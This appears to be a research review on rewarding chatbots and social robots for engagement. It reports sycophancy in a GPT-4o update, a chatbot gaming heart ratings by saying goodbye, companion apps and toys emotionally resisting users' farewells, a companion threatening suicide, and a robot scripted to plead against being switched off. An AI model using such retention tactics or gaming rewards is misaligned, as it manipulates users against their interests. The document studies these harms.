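Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues labelled past replies from the app by whether the user kept talking afterwards, which served as a proxy for engagement. They then trained a small language model to predict that label. The chatbot, GPT-J, generated four candidate replies to each message, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted score. The researchers did not train GPT-J itself on these scores.

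This selection lengthened conversations by up to 70% compared with the same chatbot without it. A thirty-day trial compared three things the scoring model could predict. Retention is the share of new users who chat with the bot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the score predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
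| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The score that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but designers can't assume that rewarding longer visits is also the best way to bring people back. Conversation length also depended on convenience, since adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

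Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating talk longer and return more often. They tracked conversation length, retention, star ratings and how often users asked for a different reply. None of these measures shows whether people were glad of the extra time or became more dependent on the app, or whether the higher-scoring replies flattered or pressured them. An angry answer also counts as a continued conversation, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that anger is one reason people keep messaging a chatbot that resists their goodbye. The Chai trial shows that rewarding engagement increases it among real users, but it can't show whether manipulation contributed to the increase.

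Meta's tests leave the same gap. In *CharacterFlywheel*, seven of the eight chatbot versions that Meta deployed after launch increased engagement, and the largest increase was 19.4% per active user. With the other version, version 12, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, even though Meta's scoring model had rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations. The team decided to keep that rate below 65% in future. The limit protects engagement from errors in the scoring model, but it doesn't address engagement that people regret. The main response metrics the team lists wouldn't detect such engagement either, since they cover matters such as refusals, preachy tone and emojis.

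### Real users and approval

A different signal pushed another Meta chatbot towards ending conversations. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained an assistant partly on whether people would leave a heart on its replies. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes kept saying goodbye to someone who was still talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

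The chatbot, which was rewarded when users left a heart on its messages, learned to exploit this by saying goodbye rather than by keeping users talking. People often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A robot rewarded for a smile at parting might likewise learn to hurry people into leaving.

The best-known case of user feedback making a model behave worse is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

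The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

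OpenAI's checks failed much as the benchmarks had in the simulated experiments. The results of its standard tests looked good, and early users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the user data was positive.

This is good evidence that approval from real people can help push a widely used model in a harmful direction, but weaker evidence about how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. It also doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable people, so the evidence for the targeting Williams and colleagues found still comes from simulated users.

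### What carries over to robots

The same learning rule applies whether the reward comes from a thumbs-up, another message or a camera's estimate of attention. But most robots that have learned this way, like Lindsey, had few actions to choose from and could not have persuaded a pharmacist to steal. Del Duchetto and Hanheide describe earlier ones that learned where to look or how to approach a group.

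A robot that speaks through a language model could manipulate people without having learned to do so from its own visitors, because a manufacturer could install a model that had already learned manipulation from chatbot users. Researchers have begun to study such robots as persuaders, for example in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025). In Williams and colleagues' experiment, some of the behaviours spread to settings outside the training. For instance, a chatbot trained on action advice also lied about bookings. Nobody seems to have tested whether such behaviours persist in face-to-face spoken conversation with a robot.

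A robot's body would also let it pressure people in ways a text chatbot can't. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a review, found five studies in which robots held eye contact to be more persuasive and four in which they moved closer. An engagement reward could reinforce these behaviours too.

#### Less data and slower trials

Of the conditions in the chatbot research, the amount of data applies least to social robots. Song and colleagues' mall robot had about 120 interactions a day. If each contained ten replies, the robot would need about 27 years to collect 12 million replies, the number used to train several of Chai's scoring models. A thousand such robots sharing their data would need about ten days.

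Useful learning may start much sooner. In the trend line that Irvine and colleagues fitted to their results, the gain in conversation length grows by about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data, starting from zero at about 26,000 replies. The mall robot could collect that many in three weeks. This estimate is rough, because the line comes from text chat and 26,000 is somewhat below the smallest dataset they tested.

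A robot also learns less from each trial. Eshuijs and colleagues needed only 600 user messages, but their models could try five replies to each message and got a score for each reply. A visitor hears only one reply and may be distracted when reacting to it. Training in advance can partly make up for this. The robot in *RILI* adapted to people within 35 interactions because its designers had already trained it on four patterns of how a partner might respond. A manufacturer could similarly train a robot's conversation on simulated visitors, but the robot's behavior would then reflect any weaknesses built into the simulation.

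#### Bystanders and homes

Manipulation is more likely to fail or be reported in a public place, where a friend can pull somebody away from the robot and a guard who hears it plead can report it. A robot that gets one engagement score for a whole group also can't easily learn which member responds to pressure. Vulnerable people would be rare in its data as well. If 2% of visitors were exploitable, the mall robot would meet about 29 of them in 12 days.

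A companion robot at home is often with its user when no one else is present, and it can remember what worked. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, considers the risk of manipulation greatest in long-term interactions, where influence can accumulate. It also describes a feedback loop in which the robot's behaviour changes the user, and data from the changed user then confirms the robot's original assumptions. A single home robot meets too few people to learn on its own which kinds of people give in to which kinds of pressure. A company that trains a shared model on conversations from thousands of homes would have data much more like Chai's.

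## How people respond when a machine resists goodbye

An engagement reward can reinforce a robot's pleas for people not to leave only if those pleas make people stay longer. The best evidence that such pleas work comes from chatbots sold as friends or partners. Evidence from robots and toys is more limited.

Software can resist a goodbye only if it detects one. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues searched chat records for 60 common ways of signing off. They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in the longest conversations, probably in part because longer conversations give these phrases more chances to appear. Still, people in the longest conversations often announce that they are leaving, which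 gives the software a clear moment to act.

### Farewells in six companion apps

The researchers then tested how six widely used companion apps reply to a goodbye. They had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user by exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged which ones contained emotional manipulation.

The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation (a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit), had no cases in 200 replies, so its true rate under these conditions is probably below 1.5%.

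| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that the user would have to stay to answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes the user as unable to leave without permission | 13% |
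| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The most common tactic is fairly mild, since a polite host might also say "You're leaving already?" Even leaving out every reply that used it, about a quarter of the five apps' farewells would still count as manipulative. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations each time, so the companions were not reacting to the end of a long relationship.

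### How much longer people stay

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then chose one of three farewell messages to send. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

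| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed afterwards | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The last column comes from a separate study, discussed below. All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the neutral one. The most effective was a hook in which Jessie said there was one more thing to say before the user left. It raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60, the paper's headline 14-fold increase, and kept users 82 seconds longer.

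The extra time is short, but a learning algorithm would detect it quickly. Suppose a bandit algorithm chose between the neutral reply and the hook, and was rewarded for how long people stayed. Those times had standard deviations of 32 and 109 seconds. After 15 goodbyes of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 29 seconds, so the algorithm would usually rank the two replies correctly. It would need about 110 goodbyes of each kind to be equally sure that emotional neglect, the weakest tactic, also beat the neutral reply. If people reacted to a robot as they did to Jessie, a robot that met 120 people a day could learn to use the hook in less than a day.

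It's less clear that people stayed against their wishes. The researchers had told them to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to go on. But the researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they meant to leave. About 43% replied politely, as if they had to end the conversation properly. After the restraint message, in which Jessie pretended to grab the person by the arm, one person offered to come back after eight that evening.

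#### Curiosity and anger

Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. Anger helped explain why people who got manipulative replies wrote more, but not why they stayed longer, probably because angry answers were short. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself because the researchers randomly assigned only the replies, not the feelings.

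A follow-up with 1,160 people supports the role of curiosity. People rated continuing the conversation as equally enjoyable with and without the hook, at about 57 out of 100, but the hook raised their curiosity from about 51 to 68. The hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the effect doesn't seem to require much of a relationship.

Good storytellers also rely on curiosity, so the hook isn't always manipulative. It depends on whether what the machine adds is worth hearing.

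### The backlash

For the last column of the table, the researchers showed each of 1,137 people one of the six goodbyes and asked how they would respond as users of the app. Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more likely to say they would stop using it. These replies also made people more willing to warn others and more inclined to hold the company liable. Some participants in the earlier experiment had already complained on Reddit, calling such replies "clingy" and "possessive".

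People rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they were no more likely to say that they would leave the app or criticise it. This weakens the protection that comes from people walking away. A reward that counts return visits could teach a robot to stop begging, because begging drives people away, without teaching it to stop using the hook.

However, this study measured what people said they would do after reading a single exchange. Someone who hears "one more thing" every evening may well get tired of it, especially if what follows is never interesting.

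### Longer relationships

Some people talk to the same AI companion for years. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had started a romantic relationship with an AI system when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats.

Much of what participants described happened when nobody was trying to leave, so it would not appear in an audit of farewells. The companions ended nearly every message with a question. When one participant mentioned being tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. Another said good morning to hers and then had to swear repeatedly that she loved it. A third participant's companion blocked her during arguments. She used up her free messages making peace and then had to pay for more.

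In the most serious case, a woman told her Character.AI companion that she wanted to end the relationship because the companion had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is wary of trying another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call these behaviours *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, meaning features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to benefit the product at the user's expense. Their study can't show how common such features are. It had only 16 participants, who chose which chats to share, and the researchers had approached some of them because they had posted about their companions online.

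#### Caring for a companion

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (June 2026), De Freitas suggests why needy behaviour might work. Psychologists distinguish attachment, which leads people to seek comfort from someone, from caregiving, which leads them to comfort someone who seems distressed. People can become attached to a celebrity or a treasured object, but neither asks them for help, as an AI companion can appear to do. Leaving the companion then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need.

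*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. One user had stopped talking to their companion for a day while wondering who would look after it if something happened.

The experiment with Jessie gives the caregiving argument little support. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, and the reply in which Jessie begged the user to stay kept people engaged for the shortest time of the five replies. But people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better as attachment grows. He also predicts that feeling responsible for a companion will help explain why some users spend less time with other people, beyond the effect of the comfort they get from it. Testing both predictions will require experiments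 lasting weeks or months.

### What people get from companions

People also stay with companions because companions help them. De Freitas's review describes experiments, some of them his own, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. The relief returned each day over a week of use but didn't build up. In another study, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students without it, and felt more connected to their university.

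Other results are less favourable. In one trial, texting daily with a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the student pairs had met briefly beforehand. Some longer studies suggest that companions may replace human company, but De Freitas points out that the two strongest did not compare the companion with a non-AI activity, so it is unclear whether the companion itself causes any harm or whether spending as much time on another activity would have the same effect.

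Heavy reliance and harm also need to be counted separately. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI. It found behaviour associated with emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the AI's judgement, in 63.2% of conversations, and visible signs of harm in 10.5%. Chat records can miss harm that happens elsewhere, and people who donate their conversations may not be typical. But the gap suggests that a designer who treated every sign of attachment as harm would take away something many people value.

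### A robot that objects to being switched off

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar test with a physical robot. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a NAO robot, planning a week of activities with it and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden operator chose the robot's replies from a script. The robot joked and talked about itself with half of the participants and kept to the task with the others.

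A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on. Only one of the 42 others did. Among those who switched it off, people who heard the plea waited an average of 10.0 seconds before trying, compared with 4.7 seconds for the rest.

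The robot's earlier manner didn't significantly affect whether people left it on, but it did affect how long they waited before switching it off. They waited longest, 14.4 seconds, when a businesslike robot begged to stay on, compared with 6.2 seconds when the robot had been chatty. The researchers suggest that the plea clashed with people's impression of the businesslike robot, so part of the delay may have been surprise rather than sympathy. Some people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, while others said they were curious what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

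A plea can therefore affect what people do with a robot, although 30 of the 43 who heard one switched it off anyway. The result is harder to apply to goodbyes, because leaving a robot on required nothing of the participants, whereas staying with one takes time. Sympathy also doesn't always change behaviour. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people gave a robot what they believed were electric shocks. They showed compassion for the robot, but under pressure from the experimenter they all went up to the maximum.

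### AI toys

Children can already buy robots and soft toys that talk through a language model. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested three of them for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The three were Miko 3, a small robot on wheels with a screen for a face; Grok, a toy rocket made by Curio; and Kumma, a teddy bear.

Miko gave the strongest reactions when the testers tried to leave. When one asked "Can I go now?", it looked scared, covered its face with its hands and rocked from side to side, then suggested another activity. It said it would be very sad when asked how it would feel if the tester went away. When a tester said they wanted to play with their friends, Miko started a nursery-rhyme video. Grok once responded to a goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together.

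All three toys also gave harmless goodbyes. Kumma, for example, said it would be there whenever the user wanted to talk. The report gives examples, not rates, so it can't show how often a child would meet resistance, and its testers were adults. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, criticizes the manufacturers on similar grounds in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), saying nobody has tested the toys on children in a realistic way.

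Miko's maker has told two US senators that its robots recognise commands to stop and cues that a session is ending. The senators' letter asked what the company had done about the behaviour PIRG found (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). Parents couldn't rely on the daily time limit, because it covered only part of the companion phone app. PIRG's testers paid for a subscription and set the limit to 30 minutes, but the robot kept going.

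A chatbot toy that keeps a child talking may expose the child to unsafe answers as well as take up time. PIRG tested seven more chatbot toys in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, and their safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

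#### Children who lost patience

UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes a different problem in a University of Washington study, where eight children aged 6 to 11 played with three Curio toys in two sessions. The children began by asking the toys' names and tickling their toes, and were disappointed when the toys didn't react. They enjoyed some of the answers, but the toys often responded poorly to harder questions. One child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children then called the toys ugly and evil and joked about throwing them in the ocean.

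The children were frustrated because the toy misunderstood them, not because it tried to keep them from leaving. A toy that understands so little probably can't keep a child playing for long, even if it resists goodbye. But these were a few children playing in a group on a university campus. A child alone in a bedroom might behave differently, and better speech recognition would remove much of what annoyed this group.

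The researchers still worry that such toys could manipulate children into attachment. Many parents seem to share the concern. In a poll reported by Common Sense Media (2026), 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56% said they did not.

### What a body adds

A robot or toy stays in the room after the conversation ends. Curio's Grok listens whenever it is on, and it joined the PIRG testers' own conversations uninvited several times. Phone apps can also contact people after a conversation ends. While one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her human boyfriend, her AI companion sent her notifications asking where she was. But people can silence a phone and put it in a pocket, while a child may see the toy every time they walk past the shelf.

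Movement makes a plea more expressive, as Miko's rocking did. According to research reviewed by Horstmann and colleagues, natural movement makes a robot seem more alive, but its behaviour matters more than its physical form. People see life even in simple shapes that move around a screen. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study wanted to leave the app Kindroid but went back because its animated companions could wave and move their mouths. So on-screen animation may provide some of what a body adds.

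Only a physical machine can approach people or block their way. In the chat experiment, Jessie's imaginary grab kept people for an average of 63 seconds, but it also drew hostile answers most often, in about a third of the conversations that continued. A real grab would surely be worse. Small movements are the more likely problem, because when someone turns to leave, a robot could edge closer without doing anything the person would complain about.

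Touch may matter most for young children. In NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026), the surgeon and child-development researcher Dana Suskind discusses the theory that babies learn best through social contact, including gentle touch, eye contact and back-and-forth exchanges. Suskind argues that AI can engage this social learning in ways earlier technology could not, which could make it a very good teacher and a risky companion. The toys in the Washington study didn't respond to tickling, so they made little use of touch.

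A cute appearance could strengthen the urge to care for a machine. In a survey mentioned in De Freitas's review, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. A soft robot shaped like an animal might combine the appeal of an AI companion with that of a pet. But Knox and colleagues note that children in the 1990s were upset when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets with hardly any body, died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis could instead grow up, find a partner and leave, which gave the child a happier way to stop.

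These examples don't separate the effect of a body from the effect of the words. In a direct test, a phone, a motionless toy and a moving robot would each give the same reply when people said goodbye, and researchers would compare how long people stayed and whether they minded.

### Where the tactics come from

A machine can resist goodbye for several reasons. Training may have reinforced replies that kept people talking. A designer may have written the reply itself or instructions for a needy character. A language model may also have learned the behaviour from human writing, which contains many reluctant goodbyes. Knox and colleagues list training data, engagement objectives, commercial incentives and the wish to make a companion believable as separate possible causes. They cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

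For the experiments, researchers wrote the robot's plea in the switch-off study and selected Jessie's replies from those the apps had produced. The studies show that clinging can work, but not that a reward signal produced it.

De Freitas and colleagues say that the origin of the apps' manipulative farewells is still unknown. Flourish's lack of them fits the idea that commercial incentives encourage such farewells, but Flourish also has a different purpose and probably different instructions. Chai fits the idea less well. It had published experiments in which it selected replies for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, so some of the manipulative farewells there may come from personalities that users wrote. The companion that threatened suicide was a user's version of a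 mentally ill character from a book. Several people in Chen and Hiniker's study had relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, so it would be wrong to assume that companies designed every behaviour the participants described to retain users.

It is just as hard to tell what the toys' makers intended. Someone must have made Miko's scared expression, but not necessarily for goodbyes. PIRG couldn't tell whether the company meant the nursery-rhyme video to draw children back in. The video may have played by mistake, since Miko sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a video game. Kumma could run on models from OpenAI or Mistral, so some of its behavior may have come from outside the toy company.

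The origin of the behaviour matters because it determines what would fix it. A designer can delete a scripted line, but changing the reward won't remove a habit learned from human text. The causes can also combine. A model might occasionally say "one more thing" because people do, and an engagement reward could then make it routine. A manufacturer could check for this by saying goodbye to the same model, under the same instructions, before and after training on engagement. The experiments with simulated users made this comparison for other harmful behaviour, and a manufacturer could make it for farewells without involving children.

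## Explicit ratings compared with engagement

A designer who doubts that engagement shows what people want can ask them directly and use their answers as the reward. Song and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same robot in a shopping-mall trial.

The robot, Sota, is 28 centimetres tall and looks like a child. It gave directions and chatted with visitors, and a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family generated its replies. Before each conversation, the robot chose one of six speech styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. Fast speech was twice as fast as slow speech.

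The researchers trained the robot in three separate runs, each with a different reward that was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the ratings run, a success was a satisfaction score of 6 or 7 out of 7, which visitors entered on a tablet straight after the conversation. In the clean-ending run, the conversation had to close with a goodbye or thanks. In the turns run, the visitor had to speak at least twice, once after the robot's greeting and once after its next remark.

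The number of turns is a proxy for engagement, but a mild one here, because twenty turns earn no more reward than two. The robot therefore has no reason to prolong a conversation that has already succeeded. A conversation can also earn the turns reward and still end cleanly, as when someone asks the way and then says thank you.

### How the robot chose a style

The robot learned by *Thompson sampling*, a bandit method that picks each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. For each style, the robot keeps two numbers, α and β. They often start at 1, and after every conversation the robot updates the pair for the style it used:

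α ← α + r

β ← β + (1 − r)

Here r is the reward, so a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. The two numbers define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate from 0 to 1 is. Its average is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as trials accumulate. To pick the next style, the robot draws a random value from each of the six curves and uses the style with the highest value. A style with few trials has a wide curve, so it occasionally produces the highest value and the robot tries it again.

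In the clean-ending run, the robot first tried every style five times. Normal-speed, concise speech succeeded in four of its five tries. If α and β each started at 1, they were 5 and 2 after those tries, with an average of 5/7, or 0.71. If the next conversation in that style ended without a goodbye, β would rise to 3 and the average would fall to 5/8, or 0.63.

Fast, detailed speech failed all five times, which gives it an α of 1, a β of 6 and an average of 0.14. A draw from this curve would be higher than a draw from the curve with an α of 5 and a β of 2 less than 1% of the time. The method therefore wastes few conversations on bad styles, but five unlucky conversations can nearly rule out a good style.

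### What each reward favoured

The results below include the initial trials. For turns, they cover only 467 of the 480 conversations because some data were missing.

| Speech style | Rating of 6 or 7 | Clean ending | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 18 of 44 (41%) | 32 of 96 (33%) | 118 of 198 (60%) |
| Slow, detailed | 19 of 39 (49%) | 0 of 9 (0%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Normal, concise | 62 of 98 (63%) | 58 of 148 (39%) | 55 of 99 (56%) |
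| Normal, detailed | 146 of 240 (61%) | 38 of 105 (36%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Fast, concise | 6 of 16 (38%) | 44 of 114 (39%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Fast, detailed | 24 of 43 (56%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 70 of 117 (60%) |

When the robot learned from ratings, it spoke at normal speed in 70% of conversations. Song and colleagues suggest that visitors found this speed familiar and easy to follow. The robot favoured detailed answers at first and later moved towards concise ones, but the two styles had nearly the same success rate.

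For clean endings, normal-speed, concise speech was narrowly ahead of three other styles. For turns, the robot mostly used two very different styles, slow and concise or fast and detailed. The researchers suggest that slow speech made the robot seem approachable, while fast, detailed answers gave people more to respond to. They didn't ask visitors about either explanation.

Fast, detailed speech shows the sharpest contrast. It had the highest success rate for turns, 59.8%, but none of its eight trials in the clean-ending run closed with a goodbye or thanks. A designer who looked only at turns would have chosen a style that seems to leave conversations without a clean ending. The ratings show no sign that visitors disliked it, though, since 24 of the 43 people who rated it gave it a 6 or 7.

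A second turn is weak evidence of satisfaction. *WildReward* (2026), which derives rewards from people's everyday conversations with chatbots, treats a follow-up question without any sign of emotion as neutral, unless the chatbot's answer was clearly good or bad. It counts a follow-up as positive engagement only if the person builds on the answer with evident interest or approval.

### Limits of the mall experiment

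The clean-ending run included eight trials of fast, detailed speech. Five were compulsory, and the robot chose the other three. A style with a true success rate of 31%, almost as high as that of slow, concise speech, would fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty.

Song and colleagues attribute the failures to detailed answers, which may prolong a conversation or open new topics. But 36% of 105 conversations with detailed speech at normal speed ended cleanly, nearly as high a share as with the best style, so detail alone can't explain why the slow and fast versions never succeeded.

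The researchers also ran the robot with randomly chosen styles for 450 conversations and scored each conversation on all three measures. In this run, 35 of the 74 conversations with fast, detailed speech (47%) ended cleanly. The two fast styles ranked highest on every measure, including ratings. With these visitors, the robot would probably have learned to speak fast under any of the three rewards.

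Most of the random run took place on holidays and most of the training on weekdays, so the researchers consider a fair comparison difficult and report the random run only in an appendix. A similar problem weakens the comparison between the three rewards. Their training runs took place on different floors or different days, so some of the differences between the learned styles may come from differences between visitors.

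The trial also can't show that learning helped, because it has no usable random baseline. The overall success rates in training were about 57% for ratings (58% with random choice), 36% for clean endings (37%) and 57% for turns (58%).

Three of the four authors judged the clean endings and turns by watching each conversation on a live video feed and voting on whether it had succeeded. The criteria leave little room for opinion, but the judges could presumably hear which style they were scoring. A robot working without them would have to detect turns and goodbyes automatically, and would make some errors.

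The trial also provides little evidence about manipulation, because the robot learned only how fast to speak and how much detail to give. It does provide some evidence that the choice of reward affects a robot's manner. To test whether ratings would discourage a robot from trying to make people stay, researchers would need to let it choose how to respond when somebody wants to leave.

### Engagement and performance in a memory game

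Another alternative to engagement is to reward the robot for what the person achieves. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues compared the two in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* (2024). They hope to use their robot in therapy with autistic children, but all the participants were adults.

Twenty university students and staff members played a memory game with a robot called QTrobot. The robot read out three, five or seven words for emotions, and the player had to reproduce the sequence on a tablet. A program estimated engagement from the player's face, head and gaze, on a scale from −1 to 1.

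The researchers divided the players into two groups with similar memory skills but different levels of measured engagement. They built a statistical model of each group that predicted how often its members would succeed and how engaged they would be. The robot used Q-learning to learn from players simulated with these models. Before each sequence, it could either choose the length or repeat the previous length and give encouraging or challenging feedback.

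| Reward | What the robot received |
|---|---|
| Performance | P: 1, 2 or 3 points for a correct sequence of three, five or seven words, and −1 for a mistake |
| Engagement | 3E, where E is the estimated engagement |
| Both | P + 3E |

If a player's engagement is 0.6, the engagement reward is 1.8 whether or not the player remembers the words. With both parts of the reward, a correct five-word sequence earns 3.8 points and a mistake earns 0.8.

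On average over 30 training runs, the robot performed worst in the game when it learned from engagement alone. The more engaged group's engagement was about the same under all three rewards. The less engaged group's engagement was lowest when the robot learned from performance alone and highest when it learned from both. In this simulation, engagement was more useful as an addition to the performance reward than as a replacement for it.

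The engagement estimates were poor, however. The program often gave a negative score to people who sat too far from the robot, even if they were looking straight at it. Some players closed their eyes to memorise the words, which also affected their scores. None of the 19 players surveyed said they had been disengaged during the easiest sequences, yet the researchers had placed nine of the 20 players in the less engaged group. Some of those nine may only have looked disengaged to the camera.

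Performance rewards also need careful design. The robot settled on five-word sequences, which players usually got right, and the researchers worried that this would become monotonous. When they increased the reward for longer sequences, the robot chose seven-word sequences more often.

A later trial with six adults compared random choices, a policy learned from the simulated players and a policy learned under a human supervisor. It was too small to show significant differences. It also didn't compare the three rewards, since both learned policies used performance and engagement together.

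### Who gives a rating

A large part of the appeal of ratings is that they work for almost any kind of interaction, including conversations with a social robot, most of which don't have right answers the way a memory game does. One weakness is that the scores depend on which users answer and how kindly they rate the robot.

Ratings in Song and colleagues' earlier field studies were skewed towards the top of the scale. If the researchers had counted a 5 out of 7 as a success, most conversations would have succeeded and the robot would have had little to learn from. Their stricter threshold solves this problem, but it gives no reward for some real improvements, such as raising a visitor's rating from 2 to 5.

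Politeness may explain part of the skew. In an experiment by Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on another computer or on paper. However, each group had only ten people, and later experiments with other devices did not find such strong effects. Asking for ratings on a separate tablet, as in the mall, is an easy precaution.

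Ratings can also depend on whether people are alone or in a group. When Sota used slow, concise speech, the odds of a high rating were about a fifth as high for people alone as for people in groups. When it used normal-speed, detailed speech, people alone were somewhat more likely than those in groups to give a high rating. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a robot could mistake the effect of a change in audience for an effect of its speaking style.

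Schiffmann, Jeschke and Richert (2025) write in *Classification of User Satisfaction in HRI with Social Signals in the Wild* that asking for feedback during a conversation interrupts it, while asking afterwards risks getting few answers. At the Deutsches Museum Bonn, they invited people who had talked to a robot called Mira to answer five short questions. The 46 people in their analysis gave an average score of 3.4 out of 5, with individual scores as low as 1.4.

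One of the five statements was "The agent motivated me to continue the conversation". The researchers averaged the answers into a single satisfaction score, so a robot trained on that score would be rewarded for getting people to talk longer. An explicit rating can therefore include a reward for engagement.

#### People who don't answer

A robot also learns more slowly when few people answer. If only one visitor in ten gave a rating, Sota would need 40 days instead of four to collect 480 ratings.

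Missing ratings are a worse problem if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a robot can either give clear directions or push people to keep talking, and it tries each style on 100 visitors. The clear style satisfies 60 visitors and the pushy style satisfies 40. With the clear style, half of all visitors give a rating, and 60% of the ratings are good. With the pushy style, half of the satisfied visitors give a rating, but only one in ten of the dissatisfied visitors does, because the others want to get away. That makes 20 good ratings and 6 bad ones, or 77% good, so the robot learns to be pushy.

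Counting a missing rating as a failure would rank the styles correctly, with 30 successes per 100 visitors for the clear style and 20 for the pushy one. But it would also encourage the robot to pester people for ratings. Song and colleagues don't report how many visitors refused to rate Sota. The other two rewards didn't depend on visitors' willingness to use the tablet, so the robot may have learned from friendlier visitors in the ratings run.

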